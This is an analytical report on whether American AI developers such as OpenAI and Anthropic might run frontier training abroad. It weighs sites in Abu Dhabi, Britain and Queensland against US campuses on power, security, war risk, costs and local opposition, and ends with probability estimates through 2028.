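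In September 2026 Anthropic leased a planned campus in Queensland from Zerra DC, a Singaporean developer. The campus would have four data halls of 360 megawatts each, 1.44 gigawatts in total, and a peak capacity of 2.16 gigawatts, according to MacroBusiness' *New QLD data centre precinct set to consume one-quarter of state's electricity* (2026). A one-gigawatt training run would fit there, but people familiar with the lease told Reuters that the site would mainly run inference, as 李 reports in *边喊“AI放缓”边扩张算力*.

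Anthropic may have changed its plans. ServerNews' *Anthropic заключила первое соглашение об аренде ИИ ЦОД в Австралии* (2026) says the company intended to train models in Australia when it first asked for changes to copyright law. A briefing from Australia's Department of Industry (2026) says the country's attraction is cheap renewable energy, and that Anthropic was building its own data centres only in the United States. Olivia Shen, an analyst quoted in USSC's *AI giant Anthropic wanted massive data centre capacity in NSW*, thinks it makes sense for the company to diversify, given local opposition and uncertain regulation at home.

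Anthropic's proposed data centre in Queensland, Australia, is behind a cattle feedlot in a farming district that is also a centre of gas production (Whiteman, *Anthropic taps a deep well of distrust*, 2026). The project won federal environmental approval in November. Within days, the Queensland government told the local council to delay its decision for 60 business days while the state finished its data centre rules and considered taking over the case (Voltgrid News, *Anthropic Queensland Data Centre*, 2026). Radar Digital's *Queensland suspends license for Anthropic data center* (2026) reports that this pushes the decision into 2027 and cites concerns about energy, water and local infrastructure.

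The concern about energy is understandable, because at full size the campus could use 47 gigawatt-hours a day, about a quarter of Queensland's current consumption. The federal government also wants large data centres to put as much power into the grid as they take out. Doing that with solar panels that average a quarter of their peak output would require nearly 8 gigawatts of peak capacity (47 ÷ 24 ÷ 0.25). Egan is right that Australia has the land and sunshine for such a project, but it would be huge.

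OpenAI's British project, Stargate UK, was far smaller. Announced in September 2025, it was to start with 8,000 GPUs in north-east England and could have grown to 31,000 (The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026)). OpenAI used more than three times 31,000 GPUs to train Astra. The project's reported aims included "sovereign compute capabilities" to help spread AI through the economy (IET's *OpenAI halts UK data centre plans over energy and regulation concerns*) and processing sensitive data within the country (Computing's *UK AI ambitions hit as OpenAI pauses major Stargate investment*), but not frontier training. OpenAI paused the project in April 2026 until regulation and energy costs improved (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026)).

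Microsoft then withdrew from a planned data centre in Essex that the British company Nscale had hoped to open in 2027. Patrizio's *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays* (2026) attributes the withdrawal to the power supply. Reuters gave no reason, but according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Withdraws From Nscale's Planned Essex AI Data Center* (2026), Nscale had reportedly learned that the site would not have enough power until the 2030s. At least in these cases, Britain could not have relieved an American power shortage.

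### Objections to the plan from both sides

A stricter policy than Egan's would allow only inference abroad, even in allied countries. The main argument for it is that moving inference abroad also relieves the capacity shortage at home. If Anthropic serves customers from a gigawatt of capacity in Queensland, it can use a gigawatt in the United States for training instead of inference, so the checkpoints and training code never have to leave the country. This works less well if the freed American capacity is spread over many small sites.

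The line between training and inference is also hard to enforce. Egan notes that developers use existing models to generate training data for new ones, which is technically inference. Brookings counts inference for research, like training, as sensitive work at a frontier site. An inference-only rule would therefore have to specify that the model's output goes to customers, not to the developer's researchers.

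Other critics think that ranking allies does more harm than good. Egan herself reports that the diffusion rule angered allies. Poland's deputy prime minister called his country's exclusion from the top group "incomprehensible", Israel convened an emergency panel, and the European Commission insisted that selling chips to the EU was an opportunity for the United States and not a security risk. Oracle said the rule would help Chinese companies. The anger could weaken US export controls, which depend on the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea because they supply essential parts of the chip industry.

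But all four of those countries were in the rule's top group, so the ranking did not insult the governments whose help mattered most. Egan also mentions the Dutch parliament's vote for a national cloud to reduce dependence on American companies, which a low ranking cannot explain. Her own plan has a similar weakness. It would rely only on Australia and Britain for frontier training abroad, leaving out Canada, France, Japan and the Netherlands, so it favours fewer countries than the rule did. Choosing two partners for a joint project would probably cause less offence than publishing a list of countries with different rights, but the countries left out would still notice.

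### The same run in Texas, Britain and Abu Dhabi

Suppose a developer proposes the same one-gigawatt frontier run at three sites. In the table, D marks a documented fact or published plan, and J marks a judgement. The British site is hypothetical.

| Check | Texas | Britain | Abu Dhabi |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chip licence | Not needed (D) | Normally not needed (D) | Not needed for OpenAI or Oracle; G42 exempt until 6 April 2027 (D) |
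| A gigawatt of power | On-site gas can supplement the grid (D) | One much-publicised site must wait until the 2030s (D) | Expected by early 2028 (D), but may slip (J) |
| Theft of weights | Already a substantial risk (J) | Slightly higher (J) | Higher, through physical access and local staff (J) |
| Legal orders for access | US warrants and court orders (D) | Secret orders under the 2016 act (D), which may not cover the site (J) | Fewer independent checks on the state (J) |
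| Pressure on a running job | Washington can restrict a model, as in June 2026 (D) | Unlikely (J) | The state can direct the utilities (D), but wants more chips (J) |
| Military attack | Iranian drones cannot reach it (D) | Unlikely short of a war with Russia (J) | Iran has threatened the site and hit others in the UAE (D) |
| Local partner | Private companies such as Oracle and Crusoe (D) | Probably a private company, with ordinary vetting (J) | G42, which has past ties to China (D) |
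| Loss to US industry | None | The whole project, if Texas could have powered it (J) | The same (J), less whatever the UAE invests in return (D) |
| Stopping or inspecting the run | A court can order a seizure, but officials have no general right to inspect (D) | Independent courts (D) and an experienced testing institute (J) | No known terms (D) |

Britain's testing institute gives it an advantage over Abu Dhabi as a training site. Anthropic says it already has arrangements with the safety institutes of the United States, Britain and Japan that include early access and sharing of technical information. But these arrangements are cooperative and would not by themselves let British officials stop a training run.

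Texas does at least as well as Britain on nearly every check, so a developer with enough power in Texas would have no security reason to leave. Of the two foreign sites, the British one is safer from theft and much safer from attack, but it might open years later. If delay costs as much per megawatt as Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated for a 100-megawatt site, opening a one-gigawatt site in 2030 instead of 2028 would cost about $11 billion.

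Whether the added safety justifies the delay depends on whose losses are counted. If choosing Britain cut the chance of a disaster, such as a stolen model or a destroyed cluster, by ten percentage points, the delay would be worthwhile only if the disaster would cost more than about $110 billion. A licensing official who includes the damage to national security could easily put the cost above that, while a developer's board that counts only the company's own losses might not.

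## Whether developers would put their largest run abroad

The big American developers could now train abroad without breaking any general US rule, but they are building their largest sites at home. If those sites open on schedule, the developers will have little need to do their biggest runs abroad before 2029. OpenAI is a partial exception, because its largest cluster could be the one in Abu Dhabi for a few months in 2028.

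### The largest sites and where the UAE would rank

Epoch AI's data centre directory covers 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing equipment. The table lists major sites of six developers. The figures are Epoch AI's estimates, except those for Pike County, which are OpenAI's own.

| Main user | Site | Megawatts for computing now | Megawatts planned | H100-equivalents planned | Expected |
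|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Abilene, Texas | 824 | 824 | 1.0 million | Running |
| OpenAI | Santa Teresa, New Mexico | 0 | 1,750 | 5.1 million | End of 2028 |
| OpenAI | Pike County, Ohio | 0 | About 8,000 | Not given | 2028 to 2032 |
| Microsoft and probably OpenAI | Fairwater, Wisconsin | 369 | 2,263 | 4.5 million | Mid-2028 |
| Anthropic | New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 | 1,925 | 1.7 million | Early 2028 |
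| Meta | Hyperion, Louisiana | 0 | 1,632 | 4.1 million | Early 2028 |
| xAI | Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,246 | 1,531 | Not given | 2027 |
| Google | Columbus, Ohio | 303 | 386 | 0.6 million | Mid-2027 |
| OpenAI | Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | 0 | 1,000 | 2.0 million | Early 2028 |

These numbers are approximate. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, about 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The ranking, dated 6 November, puts Colossus 2 at only 946 megawatts. Google also has more computing capacity than its row shows. Epoch AI credits Google's site in Pryor, Oklahoma, with 637,000 H100-equivalents, nearly twice the present figure for Columbus in Epoch AI's *Google Columbus*.

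OpenAI leased the Pike County campus in August 2026 for 20 years. The ten-gigawatt figure that news reports gave for the data centre refers to new energy supply, as Deutscher (2026) explains in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*. OpenAI (2026) puts the computing capacity at about eight gigawatts, of which the first 800 megawatts should be available in 2028. The rest depends on new power plants, permits and financing.

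Stargate UAE is planned to have less computing power than at least seven American sites due in 2028. The New Mexico site ranks first, with 5.1 million H100-equivalents according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. Fairwater and Hyperion would each have more than twice the UAE cluster's computing power. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), an April survey of OpenAI's American sites, lists the other four: Shackelford County in Texas (4.2 million), Saline Township in Michigan (2.9 million), Port Washington in Wisconsin (2.6 million) and Milam County in Texas (2.5 million). OpenAI is the intended user of five of the seven and the likely user of Fairwater.

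The order in which the sites open, however, could leave OpenAI's largest single cluster in Abu Dhabi for four or five months in 2028. Epoch AI expects the full UAE cluster in January 2028, when Abilene would have half as much computing power. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* shows that site at about 0.9 million H100-equivalents until nine more buildings open in May. The New Mexico site is not due until December.

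The gap could easily close, though. Epoch AI estimated the UAE date from a satellite image taken before the war, when only two buildings were partly built, and assumed that work on eight more would start soon afterwards. A six-month delay would close the gap by pushing the full cluster past Fairwater's opening. Shackelford County could also close it, since five of its ten buildings would match the whole UAE cluster and the developer promised to hand over the first building in late 2026.

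A gigawatt will not be enough for a record run for long. Astra needed chips drawing roughly 206 megawatts, and the power demand of the largest runs has grown 2.2-fold a year. On that trend, a run two years after Astra would need

206 MW × 2.2² ≈ 1,000 MW

or the whole of Stargate UAE, in about the middle of 2028. By the end of that year the cluster would be too small. This extrapolates from one run whose size is itself an estimate, but it suggests that Abu Dhabi would be a candidate for OpenAI's largest run for months rather than years.

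Anthropic's planned 1.44-gigawatt campus in Queensland would have more power than Stargate UAE if the state allows Anthropic's landlord to build it. The two foreign examples named in Epoch AI's directory are in Johor, Malaysia. One of them, DayOne Nusajaya, has 473 megawatts, less than half of New Carlisle's current capacity.

### What developers have said about training

OpenAI connects its American sites with training. It wrote in *Stargate Community* (2026) that Abilene was "already training and serving frontier AI systems". It said it was contracting for the Ohio campus because of its "projected long-term needs for frontier training and growing demand for our products". When it announced a search for more sites, it said it was evaluating locations "across the country".

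OpenAI has neither promised nor ruled out training at Stargate UAE, so its plans could change. But if it wanted to prepare investors and officials for frontier training in Abu Dhabi, it would probably have begun to say so by now, as it has in Ohio.

Meta is the clearest example of a developer choosing a domestic site. Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* calls Hyperion the company's "largest AI training cluster" and puts the campus's planned capacity at five gigawatts. In September, Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* still found no concrete evidence of construction on that scale, but even the 1.6 gigawatts it projects would exceed Stargate UAE's capacity.

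Microsoft has gone furthest towards training abroad. Data Center Frontier's *Inside Microsoft's Global AI Infrastructure* describes new campuses in the United Kingdom and Norway as focused partly on "large-scale AI training". That is the trade publication's wording, and large-scale training isn't necessarily a frontier run. Both countries were also on the diffusion rule's list of allies, so these campuses don't set a precedent for training in the Gulf.

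Anthropic's position is less settled. Its reported plans for Australia have shifted from training towards inference. Amodei has advised caution about very large data centres in some countries, but this is not a company rule.

Since BIS deleted its storage clause, each developer has to set its own limit on where it keeps its weights, either in its security policy or in its contracts with cloud companies. A board that wants to rule out a foreign frontier run could add a version of the old clause to the company's policy, naming the countries where staff may store unreleased weights. The rule would bind only that company, and a later board could quickly repeal it.

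### Staff, power and capital

Some of the work on a frontier run requires skilled people on site. A developer that trains at home can rely on its existing staff and share its methods with fewer new people.

The UAE would find it harder than most countries to supply such people. Just Security cites an estimate that about 15% of the UAE's AI talent studied in the country, while the domestically educated share is nearly 70% in the United States and over 90% in Israel. Foreign specialists can leave if the country comes under missile attack, and they have less reason than citizens to come back.

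Electricity is the best reason to go abroad, but American developers can partly avoid the queues for grid connections by building power plants next to their data centres. Brookings reports that they are doing this faster than their peers in most other major economies, although gas turbines are scarce. At least three of OpenAI's seven Stargate sites in the United States will use on-site gas. Up to 2.45 gigawatts of fuel cells are planned for the New Mexico site, and SB Energy plans a $33 billion power plant for the Ohio campus. Meta's agreement with its Louisiana utility will fund seven gas plants.

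This is expensive, and the Gulf's other attraction is capital. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. But according to a case study of Anthropic listed there, financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more computing power.

OpenAI's Ohio lease shows how a developer can raise the money at home. OpenAI pays nothing until finished capacity is available, and Nvidia is supporting the credit for the first 4.25 gigawatts. According to Deutscher, the Wall Street Journal reports that Nvidia would cover a loss of up to $105 billion if OpenAI dropped the lease and the landlord, SB Energy, had to sell the site. That is a large risk for Nvidia. If AI revenue disappoints, chipmakers may stop offering such guarantees, and Gulf money would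 then matter more.

Gulf investors do not need a data centre in the Gulf to invest in AI. Regional funds are reportedly discussing a share in OpenAI's next financing round, and MGX has put more money into a data centre in Paris. The pressure to build in Abu Dhabi is probably informal rather than contractual. When OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, Sam Altman called Sheikh Tahnoun "a dear personal friend", according to The National (2025). As a friend and potential investor, Sheikh Tahnoun might reasonably hope for more from OpenAI than a chatbot service.

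Gulf governments might not ask for a frontier training run. According to Just Security, most new Gulf deals apply existing AI to industries such as banking and oil. Saudi officials had begun to emphasise applications over training new models even before the war.

### What the war did to the economics

The UAE's main commercial advantage was speed, but that advantage was smaller than commonly believed. Just Security cites a model of data centre economics by two of its writers, in which connecting 100 megawatts took about 22 months in the UAE before the war and two years in the United States. A two-month lead would help, but it would not by itself persuade a developer to move its most valuable work.

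The paper then estimates how the war might affect returns. It assumes a six-month delay, a 10% rise in construction costs excluding computing equipment, and an annual war insurance premium of 0.5% of the capital cost. Under these assumptions, which the paper describes as relatively conservative, returns in the UAE are likely to fall below those in the United States.

A rough calculation shows why. It uses Phillips-Robins and colleagues' estimate that a year's delay at a 100-megawatt site costs $543 million, and Epoch AI's typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt, of which $14 billion is for things other than computing hardware. It also assumes five years of insurance.

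| Effect of the war on a 100-megawatt site | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Six months' delay | Half of $543 million | $272 million |
| Dearer construction | 10% of $1.4 billion | $140 million |
| War insurance for five years | 5 × 0.5% of $4.4 billion | $110 million |
| Total | | $522 million |

On the same basis, the prewar lead of two months would be worth about $90 million, so the war costs the site nearly six times what it used to gain from being faster. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a doubled power price would cost $441 million, which implies that an American site's lifetime power bill is about that size. Even free electricity in Abu Dhabi would therefore save less than the war costs.

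These figures describe returns to the owner of the chips, which at Stargate UAE is likely to be G42. A state-linked company may accept a poor return to make its country important in AI, so it could charge OpenAI a rent that leaves out the extra cost. But a low rent would not help a developer that needs a cluster by a certain month if the cluster opens six months late.

A lasting peace would reverse part of this by making insurance cheaper and letting ports work normally, and UAE officials could still give AI sites priority for land and power. Just Security's comparison is also an average for 100-megawatt projects. According to Epoch AI, the largest American sites have gone from empty land to operation in under two years, so a well-organised builder in either country can beat the average.

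### American opposition after the November elections

Voter opposition in the United States may do more than Emirati subsidies to move data centres abroad. On 3 November 2026, towns and counties in ten states voted on 41 measures to restrict data centres, according to CNBC figures in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Bloomberg found only one town that voted in favour of data centres. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) attributes the results to anger over utility bills and pollution. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) adds worries about land use and local control.

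Texas matters most to OpenAI, which has three of its seven American Stargate sites there. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa called during the campaign for a data centre moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions, according to Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*. Senator-elect James Talarico wants to end the state's sales tax exemption for data centres, which is projected to cost nearly $3.3 billion. Hinojosa's position matters more because the exemption is a state law and Talarico will serve in Washington.

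A moratorium's effect would depend on whether it covered sites already under construction. The sites in Shackelford and Milam counties account for 3.2 of the roughly 9 gigawatts that Epoch AI expects from Stargate's American sites, counting cooling and other overheads, and losing both would seriously set back OpenAI's plans for 2028. A ban covering only new projects would be much less disruptive. Lordstown, Ohio, for example, has banned future data centres, but OpenAI's partners are keeping their site there. Because a large site takes about two years to build, such a ban in early 2027 would mainly affect training runs in 2029 and later.

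Developers can also try another US state before going abroad. Louisiana's governor has celebrated Meta's expansion, and part of the Ohio campus is on land that the US Department of Energy controls, which may give it some protection from local politics. Foreign voters have objections too, and Anthropic is facing them in Queensland.

OpenAI is also trying to buy goodwill. Three days after the elections, it announced a "community compact" and began calling its data centres "compute campuses" (Combs, 2026, *OpenAI announces data centre community compact after political earthquake*). In Ohio, it has promised $40 million for local grants and up to $84 million in AI credits for students, and says other electricity customers will not pay for the site's grid upgrades.

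The wartime costs in the table come to about $5.2 billion for a gigawatt, some 40 times what OpenAI has promised Ohio for the entire eight-gigawatt project. A developer could therefore offer American communities far more than it does now before the Gulf became the cheaper choice. Money will not win over everyone, though, and residents who dislike noise, gas turbines or AI itself may refuse any offer.

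If opposition does push computing abroad, developers will probably move inference first and keep their American chips for training.

### Spreading one run over several sites

A developer that cannot get enough power in any one place could split a run among several sites, one of them abroad. In the simplest method, each site holds a full copy of the model, processes different text and calculates how its copy should change. The sites then exchange and average these changes, and each applies the average so that the copies stay identical. A frontier run repeats this step a great many times.

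The exchange is the difficult part, because the list of changes is about as large as the model. Suppose, for illustration, that the model is two terabytes, the link carries one terabit a second, and each step needs 20 seconds of calculation. Two terabytes are 16 terabits, so each exchange takes 16 seconds. If the chips have to wait for each exchange, a step lasts 36 seconds instead of 20, and a 100-day run takes 180 days.

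Engineers can shorten the wait by compressing the changes or sending them while the chips work on something else. They can also let each site train alone for longer between exchanges. If the sites exchanged changes every 100 steps, the same link would add less than 1% to the running time. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, and averaging them can lose some of what they learned. It is uncertain how large that loss would be in a frontier run, and a developer would be testing it on its most expensive project.

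Distance would add little delay to a training run split between Texas and Abu Dhabi, since light in a glass fibre would take roughly 65 milliseconds to travel between them, compared with 20 seconds for a training step. The capacity and safety of the cables matter more, and Iran has threatened to attack cables in the region. When a link fails, the sites have to wait or let their copies of the model diverge further.

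The industry is working on distributed training, mostly inside the United States. Data Center Frontier presents Microsoft's Fairwater sites as a blueprint for "distributed supercomputing", and Epoch AI lists the Wisconsin site under a project called Microsoft AI WAN (wide-area network, which links distant sites). *Data Centers 2026* describes training across several campuses as a growing focus and cites Google's clusters around Omaha and Columbus. A ranking of single sites therefore understates the computing power Google can use for one run.

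Improvements in distributed training would not clearly favour foreign sites. They would let a developer add 400 megawatts of capacity in Abu Dhabi to a cluster in Texas, but they would also let it combine ten medium-sized American sites instead of finding one very large plot. The American option needs shorter cables and involves only one government.

Keeping the whole run in one country would also confine the security problems to that country. Doing even a tenth of the work in Abu Dhabi would expose the whole model there. A link of one terabit a second is about a million times faster than the six-month test allows for a model of this size.

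Another way of dividing the work suits a foreign site much better. In the later stages of training, a model attempts large numbers of problems, a program grades the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make good answers more likely. Producing the attempts is inference. A cluster in Abu Dhabi could receive updated weights from Texas, generate attempts and send back only text, which needs far less outgoing capacity than a full set of weight changes. An unreleased model's weights would still be in Abu Dhabi, but the code that adjusts them could stay in the United States. A developer could do a good deal of frontier training abroad this way and describe the site fairly accurately as an inference cluster.

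### An estimate for the next two years

OpenAI is the only developer with a large site planned in the UAE, so the chance that the UAE hosts a developer's largest run by the end of 2028 depends mostly on OpenAI. Four steps would have to happen, and the percentage for each is a judgement that assumes the steps above it have happened.

| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| Stargate UAE reaches about a gigawatt by mid-2028 | 40% |
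| OpenAI rents most of it | 70% |
| Delays in the United States leave it as OpenAI's largest available cluster | 25% |
| OpenAI accepts the risks and does its largest run there | 30% |

Multiplying the four probabilities gives about 2% (0.40 × 0.70 × 0.25 × 0.30 ≈ 0.02). Sites in allied countries add a little, mainly because of Microsoft's plans in Britain and Norway. The chance that any of the six developers does most of its largest run outside the United States by the end of 2028 is therefore perhaps 5%. For the end of 2030, about 10 to 15% seems reasonable, because any restrictions that American states pass in 2027 would have taken effect by then.

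There is a much higher chance, around 25%, that a developer will do at least a tenth of the computing for a frontier model abroad by the end of 2028. Most of that probability comes from the possibility of generating practice answers abroad, since a company could move this work to a foreign cluster without a new building or a public decision.

The strongest evidence that these numbers are too low would be an OpenAI lease for Stargate UAE that mentions training. Satellite images showing eight more buildings nearing completion in Abu Dhabi while the sites in Wisconsin and New Mexico fall a year behind would also be evidence. A Texas moratorium that stopped work already under way would justify raising the third step from 25% to perhaps 50%, which would double the UAE estimate to only 4%. A renewed war or a licence condition against frontier training would push that estimate towards zero.

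The central forecast would be proved wrong if a leading developer announced that it had trained its best model mainly outside the United States. The forecast about partial training is harder to check, because satellite images can show how many chips a building might hold, but not whether the chips' output goes to customers or is used to train the next model.
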